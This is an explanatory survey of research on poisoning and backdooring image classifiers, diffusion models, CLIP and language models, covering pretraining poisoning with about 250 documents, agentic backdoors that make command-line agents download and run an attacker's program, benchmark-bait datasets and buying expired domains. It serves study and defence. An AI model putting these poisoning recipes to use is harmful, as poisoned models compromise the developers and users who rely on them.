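Both versions of Data-Chain Backdoor leave the classifier's training loss unchanged, since the classifier's owner trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Only the from-scratch version also leaves the generator's training loss unchanged.

The distinction affects who could carry out the attack. Lu and colleagues describe an attacker who trains and publishes the generator, and who can therefore use any loss. With the standard loss, an outsider could in principle produce the same generator by poisoning an honest developer's training images, but would need to control a very large share of one class. The experiments don't test how small that share could be. The restored fine-tuning attack requires control of the training code.

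The more recent *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) changes both the noising process and the generator's loss from the start, so that the generator responds to a small pattern in the noise during part of the denoising. Ordinary random noise sometimes triggers this response, so the attacker doesn't need to insert anything when the developer generates images. In the main tests, between 3% and 29% of the generated images of the attacked class contained a magenta square as a result.

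Classifiers trained normally on this output inherited the backdoor. When the generator drew the wrong class for the label, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets. When the labels were true, it succeeded 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 28% and 64% on the two sign datasets. These figures come from the slow standard sampler. With a faster sampler, which developers are more likely to use, the true-label success rate fell to between 18% and 49%. Altering the loss gave the attacker more control over which pictures carried the square, but attacking with true labels remained difficult.

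### Tampering with generation instead of training

An attacker can also leave the generator's weights unchanged and interfere while it produces images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can access the victim's original images and controls the step that makes new versions of them. Someone who writes a malicious augmentation library would have similar access. The attacker also needs a surrogate classifier, which in the main tests had the same architecture as the victim's.

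Xiang and colleagues first tried adding existing triggers to images after generation. Across six small datasets, COMBAT's average success rate fell from 22.7% on real images to 7.9% on generated ones. Even 22.7% is far below the rate Huynh and colleagues reported, but most of these datasets had about 100 images per class or fewer.

Their explanation is that a clean classifier remains more confident about the true class when a trigger is added to a generated image than to a real one, so the victim's classifier is less likely to learn the trigger. On an ImageNet subset, average confidence was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones. Higher confidence can't be the full explanation, because on pictures of pets it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate still dropped from 18.1% to 4.4%.

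The paper's proposed method, InvLBA, changes the compressed representation of an image partway through denoising. The remaining steps turn that change into part of a natural-looking picture, and the trigger never has to pass through the encoder as a faint pattern of pixels. With 20% of the target class's images poisoned, the average success rate was 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on car models to 98.3% on the small version of CIFAR-10. Twenty people who knew what to look for did no better than chance at picking the poisoned image out of groups of five.

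The method trains its trigger to make a fixed surrogate predict the target class, without COMBAT's penalty for fooling clean classifiers. Some of the 71.7% might therefore occur even if the victim had trained only on clean images. The trigger is also awkward to use, because the attacker has to pass each test image through the same altered generation process and can't use a physical object such as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses instead.

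## Poisoned documents in language-model pretraining

To poison an image dataset, an attacker supplies pictures along with labels or captions. Language models learn from plain text, which needs no separate labels. Training software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model tries to predict every token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the loss is

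$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Language-model pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, with the next token as the label. Whoever writes a document therefore chooses both the inputs and the labels. The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poisoning mostly disappears, because the "correct" next token is whatever the document's writer put there.

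Developers pretrain a language model on text gathered from public websites, including personal pages and blogs, so anything published online may become a training example. They then post-train the model on much smaller, usually private datasets to make it follow instructions and use tools. An attacker who can only post web pages cannot tamper with this later stage.

### About 250 documents at every model size

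Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an outsider could plausibly supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters.

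"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Each model was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so larger models saw proportionally more clean text. Each dataset also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began as normal text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. An attacker might put such a phrase on a website to make the site useless to any backdoored model that retrieves it.

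This behaviour is easy to measure in a model right after pretraining. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as unpredictable as choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. They gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the output was already clearly damaged.

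The table shows approximate results for 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not weaken. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models ended between 355 and 460. With 100, the backdoor became reliable in none of them.

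Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in these runs, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. The backdoor appeared after a model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them. This is the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data, because only the amount of text changed.

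The number of poisoned documents needed to degrade a model's output did vary somewhat. It was about 150 to 250 for the 600-million-parameter model and about 100 to 125 for the two largest. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have used slightly too few to degrade the larger models' output.

### Why more clean text does not dilute the poison

The result fits Manoj and Blum's theory, in which clean data can't counteract a trigger that never occurs in it, although their theorem covers much simpler models.

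Training in small batches probably also helps the attacker. When a batch contains a poisoned document, that document's share of the gradient depends on the batch size, not the corpus size. A larger corpus mainly adds batches without the trigger. The SAILS fine-tuning experiments are consistent with this, since small batches helped the poison withstand extra clean data there too.

Gibberish is also an unusually easy thing to teach. A model can't predict random tokens, but it can stop being confidently wrong about them. Suppose that a model expecting normal prose gives the random token that actually comes next a probability of one in a billion. Its loss on that token is about 20.7. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is

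$$\ln(50{,}000) \approx 10.8$$

The model can get this improvement without learning any particular answer. It needs the trigger only for the first few random tokens, because after that it can predict from the gibberish itself what kind of text is coming.

Anthropic's summary describes the backdoor as low-stakes. It leaves open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and ignoring safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The gibberish tests used pretrained models, and the summary lists surviving post-training among the difficulties an attacker still faces. The full study also tested the order in which poisoned data appears in training and found similar vulnerabilities in fine-tuning.

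There is also the practical objection that an attacker's main difficulty may be getting any text into the training set, not writing enough of it. Souly and colleagues make this point, adding that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. They use it to argue that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. That seems fair for an attacker who can reliably get one page included, but learning that 250 documents can be enough is more useful to someone who has a few hundred pages and doesn't know which ones a developer will collect.

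### A backdoor that has to survive post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a much harder attack, in which a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean post-training and then makes an agent take a harmful action. Their agents turn a user's request into commands for the computer to run. The attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the command.

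Three models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch using the architecture of Qwen3, an open family of language models. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the total, or 100 million tokens, and were placed at random positions in the training data.

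The models then went through three stages of clean post-training. The first trained them with the ordinary next-token loss on about 150,000 examples of instructions, command-line tasks and safe answers. The second used direct preference optimisation on 9,369 pairs of answers to train them to prefer safe ones. The third used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to 200 command-line tasks. The last two stages use different losses, but the developer chose them and the attacker had no influence on any of the three stages, so the attack is poison-only.

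Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so someone has to plant it where the agent will read it. The other was a feature of ordinary file paths, which can appear in the input without any action by the attacker, as can the name in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film reviews.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. "Demonstrations" imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. "Declarations" looked like ordinary technical documents and stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

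### At least one success in 32 tries

To measure success, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain it, which estimates the attack's success rate on a single try. The table gives both measures for declarations after all post-training. The range covers three training runs.

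| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 | Range across runs | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

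Hu and colleagues justify the 32 tries by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care whose computer is compromised. The single-try rate is a better measure of one user's risk from one request. On a single try, the file-path trigger worked on the largest model about half the time, and the rare string worked less than 2% of the time.

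If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each try, the two measures would be related by

$$\text{Pass@32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

With $p$ at 1.8%, this gives 44%, about four times the 10.5% measured. The successes with the rare string must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts. All 32 tries failed on roughly nine prompts in ten, and about one try in six worked on the rest.

The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because the prompts also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script can be natural. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used unrelated tasks such as searching files and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The file-path trigger may work better partly because the attacker's command fits the request.

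### What the clean comparisons rule out

Models pretrained without poison did not produce the attacker's command on any prompt, so the poison caused the behaviour. Poisoned models never produced it when answering a standard set of clean command-line requests, and produced it at most 0.06% of the time on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed.

Those tests don't fully establish what triggers the file-path backdoor. Hu and colleagues showed that it works about equally well on paths that appeared in the poisoned data and on new paths with the same feature (92.2% and 92.0% for the largest model after instruction training). But the clean prompts they describe were general command-line tasks, not set-up requests with other kinds of paths, so the backdoor might activate on a wider range of set-up requests than the attacker intended.

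Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of clean requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. These scores are low, even allowing for tasks with more than one correct command, so the experiment concerns small and rather weak agents. It also counted commands in the agents' answers without running them on a victim's machine, although an AI judge considered 98.5% of the file-path commands and 93.7% of the rare-string ones usable as written.

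### How the backdoor got through

Before post-training, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 0.4% with the rare string. It had not yet learned the conversation format that the test used. Pass@32 rose to 13.1% after instruction training and 13.8% after preference training, then fell to 10.5% after reinforcement learning. With the file path, Pass@32 was 92.0% after instruction training and barely changed after that.

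The clean instruction data didn't remove the backdoor, and it taught the model the skills needed to carry the backdoor out. A model that can't yet write commands in response to requests can't carry out a backdoor that consists of writing one. Testing the pretrained model would also have been an unreliable way to check for the backdoor. Across the three runs with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before post-training, but was above 87% in all three afterward.

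Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. In the largest model they reached 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, again with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations later overwrite the pattern of response a model learns from demonstrations, but that it learns something more like a belief from declarations, which they never correct. The results fit this account, but the experiments don't test it directly, and the two kinds of document differ in format as well as content.

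A data filter that looks for text resembling an assistant's conversations would therefore catch the weaker kind of poison and miss the stronger one.

Earlier work had found that some backdoors from pretraining survive post-training in chatbots. Hu and colleagues cite one such study, by Zhang, Rando and others, and based their demonstrations on its conversation-style poison. They also cite Graf and colleagues (2026), who found that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines, and Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor without including its trigger in the pretraining text. Hu and colleagues' work is new in that the backdoor triggers an action by an agent and had to survive training stages that included reinforcement learning.

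### A constant count and a rising success rate

Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one, while Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on larger models. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In their gibberish study, Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and clean data together. In their agent study, Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so only model size varied.

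Gibberish may be easy enough for every model to learn from 250 documents, which would leave larger models little room to do better. Their only advantage was that they learned it sooner. The agent's command is much harder to plant, so a difference in ability has a large effect on the success rate. Another possible explanation, though a less simple one, is that larger models learn rare associations more easily but extra clean data weakens them, and the two effects cancelled out in the gibberish study. However, the runs with half and twice the data showed little sign of dilution, at least in the two smaller models.

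Converting the poisoning rates to tokens shows how much harder it is. All the agent results in this table are for declarations in the 4-billion-parameter model and come from single training runs, with 32 tries per prompt.

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13-billion model | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable |
| Agent, file path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |
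| Agent, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Agent, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Agent, rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

About half a million poisoned tokens were enough for a reliable gibberish backdoor. Nearly as many tokens, spread over ten times as many documents, made the agent issue the attacker's command at least once on 14 prompts in 1,000, and on 0.07% of single tries. The same tasks without the trigger gave no successes, so the backdoor does persist at this rate, as Hu and colleagues emphasise, but it barely works as an attack. They also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the agents never produced the command. The 250-document figure therefore applies to the gibberish backdoor and shouldn't be generalised to other backdoors in language models.

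In a few of the smaller runs, the clean data grew with the model, which is closer to the design of the gibberish study. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Pass@32 after post-training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rate neither stayed constant nor rose steadily with model size, but each figure comes from one run, and runs differed considerably in the main experiments, so the order is weak evidence of a pattern.

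The amount of text an attacker must supply depends on whether harmful actions require a fixed quantity of poison or a fixed share of the corpus. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a fixed quantity of 100 million tokens might still be enough, or about half a million documents of the length used here, whereas a fixed 0.1% would be ten billion tokens. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, the trend rests on three sizes up to 4 billion parameters, and for the rare string the ranges of the individual runs overlap. Many developers also add a "midtraining" phase on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on the poison is unknown.

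### Poison in the post-training data

Fewer clean training stages follow when an attacker poisons the post-training data instead of the pretraining data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes experiments that poisoned less than 1% of the instruction-training examples. The model almost never showed the backdoor behaviour at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning then strengthened it. The paper argues that the stage at which the poison enters does not matter, as long as a dormant backdoor exists when reinforcement learning begins.

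By contrast, reinforcement learning left the command-line agents' backdoors roughly unchanged or slightly weaker. This may be because the two behaviours are rewarded differently. In the amplification experiments, the model learned to call an "oracle" (the paper's term). If such a call helps the model complete its training tasks, ordinary rewards will encourage it, whereas downloading an attacker's program earns no reward.

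Coding agents face this risk from downloaded models as well as downloaded data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Only the poisoned dataset is sure to leave the training loss unchanged. A poisoned checkpoint may not, and a developer who downloads one can't easily tell how it was made.

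### Benchmarks as bait

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that an attacker can attract developers to a dataset containing a backdoor if the dataset also raises a model's score on a popular benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. BenchDoor attacks therefore have to improve the score as well as plant the backdoor.

In the simplest version, the attacker poisons a training set but doesn't change the benchmark's test questions. In another version, the attacker controls both the training set and the test questions. The attacker puts the backdoor in the training set and adds a shortcut to both, so that a model that learns the shortcut scores higher on the benchmark.

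The remaining versions poison only the test questions. Developers are supposed to keep these out of training, so the poison shouldn't affect a model, but some developers train on them anyway, by accident or to improve their ranking. Wu and colleagues tested training directly on the questions and two less direct practices. In one, the developer asks a language model to write new training examples based on the test questions. In the other, the developer also deletes any new example too similar to an original question.

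They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and open-ended questions, with 2% to 10% of the source data poisoned. With five versions of the attack, this made 30 combinations, and the benchmark score rose in all of them. The attack success rate on new triggered inputs was between 82.33% and 100%. After rewriting and removal of similar examples, the success rate was still at least 90.33%.

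The choice of triggers probably explains much of this resistance to rewriting. Two of the three triggers were topics, such as posts about AI, which the backdoored classifier labelled negative. A rewritten post about AI is usually still about AI, so the trigger survives unless the rewriter changes the subject. The third was a change in how a multiple-choice question labels its options, which survives if the rewriter keeps the layout. The filter checks for resemblance to the test questions but not whether an answer is right, so it isn't especially likely to remove a poisoned example. These results don't show that an arbitrary string used as a trigger would survive.

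Wu and colleagues measured the benchmark gains on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks against the same model before fine-tuning. Most relevant training data would improve on that baseline, so the gains don't show whether the poisoned dataset beats a clean alternative, which a developer choosing between datasets would want to know. The topic triggers also make users more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. In the open-ended task, the model refused harmless requests for help with preventing self-harm or drug overdoses, so users who needed that help would be refused even with no attacker involved.

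## What attackers gain and lose when they cannot touch the loss

A BenchDoor attacker only has to publish a dataset that other people want to train on, while someone planting a blind backdoor has to get into the victim's codebase. The table below compares the main attacks by the access they require, including two not yet discussed. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes poisoning attacks on models that learn to match images with text. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes DIFF2, an attack on diffusion models that clean up images before they reach a classifier.

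| Attack | What was altered | Access it takes | Amount of poison | Reported result | Victim's loss unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets-style patch, simple classifiers | Images and labels | Adding to the training set | 5–20% | 97–100% success | Yes |
| Sleeper Agent | Faint pixel changes, true labels | Supplying images of one class | 1% | 85% success if the architecture is known | Yes |
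| GCB | Labels only | Annotating images | 0.5% | 92% success | Yes |
| Chosen batches | Which clean images the model sees, and when | Code in the data-loading system | None | 49–91% success with the better trigger | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues' square | Images and captions | Adding to a small fine-tuning set | 10% | Square in 73% of pictures for one caption | Yes |
| Nightshade | Faint pixel changes, true captions | Posting images online | 100 images with 100,000 clean ones | 85% of pictures for one concept wrong | Yes |
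| Gibberish backdoor | Web documents | Publishing web pages | 250 documents | Reliable up to 13 billion parameters | Yes |
| Image-text backdoor | Images and captions | Posting captioned images | 0.01% | 50% success | Yes |
| Data-Chain Backdoor | A generator's images of one class | Publishing the generator | 5% of the classifier's data | 63–100% success | Classifier's yes, generator's only if trained from scratch |
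| DIFF2, poison-only | Fine-tuning images | Supplying those images | 0.3–2% | 42–79% success | Yes |
| DIFF2, default | The training procedure | Publishing a trained model | As much as the attacker likes | 79–82% success | No |
| BadDiffusion | The noise mixture and the loss | Publishing a trained model | 5% in most CIFAR-10 settings | Triggered noise gives a chosen picture | No |
| Blind backdoor | The computed loss value | Write access to the victim's code | None stored | 99% success on ImageNet | No |

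The results can't be ranked because "success" means something different in almost every row. The access column is more informative. Among the attacks that don't change the loss, one requires a website and another requires code running inside the victim's data loader.

The argument that attacks that don't change the training loss widen the threat rests on three claims, each partly true: far more people can supply data than can change a company's training code, they can do it without knowing how the company trains, and the company can't find the attack by reading its own code.

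### Buying a place in the dataset

Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set, and they study the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could reliably get them in.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves, often years later. Some of the domain names on the list will have expired by then. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve any picture they like to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maker and the later user see different data.

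At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets studied for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The attack gets cheaper as a dataset ages, but an attacker doesn't have to wait. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, domains covering 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

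The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, because they counted only downloaders who used a single internet address to fetch nearly all of their images.

This attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To see if that matters, Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that suited their purpose on domains they could have bought for $1,000, and replaced the matching pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on that copy gave a particular picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made an image-safety filter flag a harmless picture more than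 90% of the time. Both attacks target one known image, and a backdoor that works on any image would probably need more replaced images.

Text datasets have a similar weakness. Language-model developers use snapshots of Wikipedia taken on a predictable schedule. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets have adopted their checks, and the researchers also added support for such checks to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. One reason may be that a strict check also throws out images that have changed harmlessly. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images no longer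 closely matched the originals, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled.

A search for signs that somebody had already used the attack found only one domain, in a dataset of three million images, that had changed hands and now served different pictures, which were advertisements. The attack had been possible for years, but there is no evidence that anyone used it.

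More recently, DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reported an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often train on. The audit found propaganda from two networks of sites, Pravda and Glassbridge, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. The networks did not need to buy expired domains to do this. Military lawyers are also discussing data poisoning. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) calls it a possible "centre of gravity" for operations that depend on AI, and mentions earlier work on the legal authority for American poisoning operations.

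### People who publish poison in protest

In 2026 a different group of outsiders began supplying bad data openly. Poison Fountain, a project Futurism covered in January, gives website owners links to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. They can hide these links in their pages for AI crawlers to find. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Designers have also released a free font that makes scrapers collect gibberish from a page (TechSpot, *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish*, 2026). An essay in Stuff (2026) places these efforts in a tradition of civil disobedience and sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls.

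The Reddit group's best-known success was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members posted the story, and then a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, repeated it. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) suggests that this second source made the story appear corroborated.

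This was probably a search tool finding and summarising a fresh page, not training-data poisoning, because the posts gave the date of death as 7 June and the summary was repeating them by 25 June. The same is probably true of an example in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, in which a writer claimed on a web page to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Both cases show how easily false text reaches an AI product, but they provide little evidence about what survives filtering and then changes a model's parameters.

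Protest poison may also be weak in training. Unlike a rare trigger, a false claim or a buggy program competes with a huge amount of correct text and code, so the number of examples needed should grow with the clean data, as it did for Nightshade. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, reports that AI companies filter and review their data long before training. It presents specialised systems in hospitals and banks as a greater concern, since they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. These systems may well be easier to damage, but their data is also less likely to come from Reddit.

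Supplying data takes less access than changing code if the victim trains on public data and a small number of poisoned examples is enough. Not every attack that leaves the training loss unchanged meets these conditions. Data-Chain Backdoor and the backdoor in command-line agents both took far more poison than most outsiders could easily supply. Buying a domain also doesn't give an attacker access to a company's private post-training data.

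### Does the attacker need to know how the victim trains?

Contrastive learning is a good test of whether poisoning depends on the victim's loss, because this loss contains no classes for an attacker to aim at. The best-known example, CLIP, trains an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a batch of $n$ pairs of image $a_i$ and caption $b_i$, half of the loss is

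$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\exp\big(\langle f(a_i),\,g(b_i)\rangle/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\langle f(a_i),\,g(b_j)\rangle/\tau\big)}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures how similar two embeddings are and $\tau$ sets the scale. The other half does the same with images and captions swapped. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. Classes come in only afterwards, when a user compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a basketball" and takes the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

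Carlini and Terzis started with targeted poisoning, pairing one image with several captions that mentioned the label they wanted and adding the pairs to a dataset of three million. Three such pairs made the trained model give the image that label, out of 1,000 possible ones, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 pairs worked 20% of the time. An earlier attack on a different kind of training, which uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, about a thousand times as large a share.

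One backdoor attack added a small checkerboard patch to many different images and paired them with captions for the target label. Poisoning 0.01% of the data (300 images) gave an attack success rate of 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

Carlini and Terzis write that their results do not depend on the exact training technique. This is a reasonable expectation, but their main experiments all used one implementation of CLIP with its default settings. They also had to adapt the attack to a model with separate encoders for images and text. If a poisoned image always comes with the same caption, training can lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which leaves the image encoder unpoisoned. Using many different captions makes it easier for training to move the image's embedding instead. An attacker can work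 this out without knowing the loss formula, but must know that the model has two encoders.

Whether the backdoor works also depends on how the user applies the finished model, which the attacker doesn't control. Sometimes the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not when the researchers trained a small classifier on top of the image embeddings.

Simple poison also transferred surprisingly well in the earlier cases, and the BadNets patch worked even on a random forest. It seems to be enough that training rewards a model for connecting whatever appears together. Poison optimised on a surrogate transfers less well, as Sleeper Agent and the tennis ball trigger showed when the victim used a different architecture. There is therefore good evidence that attackers don't need to know the victim's loss, but they can do without knowing the victim's recipe mostly when the poison is crude and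 visible.

### What reading the code leaves out

If the attacker has only changed the data, a review of the training code will find nothing wrong. But poison leaves traces elsewhere that the victim can look for.

The attacks in the earlier cases left high losses on falsely labelled images, lower accuracy on the target class, or triggers in a generator's ordinary output. If an attacker replaced an image through an expired domain, the domain's ownership record will also have changed.

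Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoor left a particularly clear trace in the model's embeddings. Two unrelated natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1. After they poisoned 0.01% of the data, any two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, five standard deviations higher than expected. The backdoor works by gathering all triggered images near the target label, so some clustering is hard to avoid. However, a defender needs triggered images, or a guess at the trigger, to measure it.

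DIFF2 leaves a trace in the model's output. Li and colleagues added heavy noise to clean images and had the diffusion model reconstruct them. A backdoored model tended to add something like the trigger, so the classifier put many of the reconstructions in the same class. Reconstructions from clean models were spread across more classes. The difference was clear for backdoors aimed at one class, but backdoored and clean models overlapped considerably when the backdoor was designed only to cause errors. The trace also depends on the trigger being a pattern that fools classifiers by itself. Li and colleagues compared ten backdoored models with ten clean ones, which is enough to show that the trace exists but too few to estimate how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

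### The price of leaving the loss alone

Most comparisons between loss-free and loss-altering attacks change several things at once, but DIFF2 tests both versions of one attack on the same dataset and kinds of model.

The target is a defence against adversarial images called adversarial purification. The defender adds a moderate amount of noise to every incoming image and has a diffusion model remove it, which usually washes out the adversarial changes as well. DIFF2 makes the diffusion model preserve one particular pattern $r$, which the attacker has optimised to fool a surrogate classifier. A triggered image is a blend,

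$$x_r = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, r$$

where $x$ is a clean image and $\alpha$ is small (0.05 by default). This $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger and has nothing to do with the poisoning rate. In the default attack, the attacker fine-tunes the diffusion model with the loss

$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon^{*}-\epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\big\|^2$$

and publishes it. Here $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are the clean and triggered images after mixing with noise, $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^{*}$ are the noise added to each, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

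Both terms are the standard noise-prediction error. The attacker's extra control is limited to setting $\lambda$, pairing every clean image with a triggered one, and training on the triggered images only at the less noisy steps, which are the ones purification uses. None of this requires the network to learn anything beyond what ordinary training on triggered images would teach it.

In the poison-only version, the victim fine-tunes a clean diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with triggered images mixed in, using the ordinary loss. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered images that the classifier gets wrong after purification.

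| Diffusion model | Images poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 89.2% | 11.6% |
| Poison-only DIFF2 | 0.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |
| Poison-only DIFF2 | 1% | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Poison-only DIFF2 | 2% | 88.9% | 79.1% |
| Default DIFF2, one surrogate | Attacker trains | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| Default DIFF2, main result | Attacker trains | 89.0% | 81.7% |

The paper gives a success rate of 81.7% for the default attack. In a later comparison, that figure is for a trigger prepared on three surrogate classifiers, and a trigger prepared on one gets 78.6%. The poison-only test used one surrogate, so 78.6% is the fairer figure to compare it with. Against that figure, an attacker who could poison 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images, did at least as well without changing the loss. At 0.3%, or 150 images, the success rate was about half as high.

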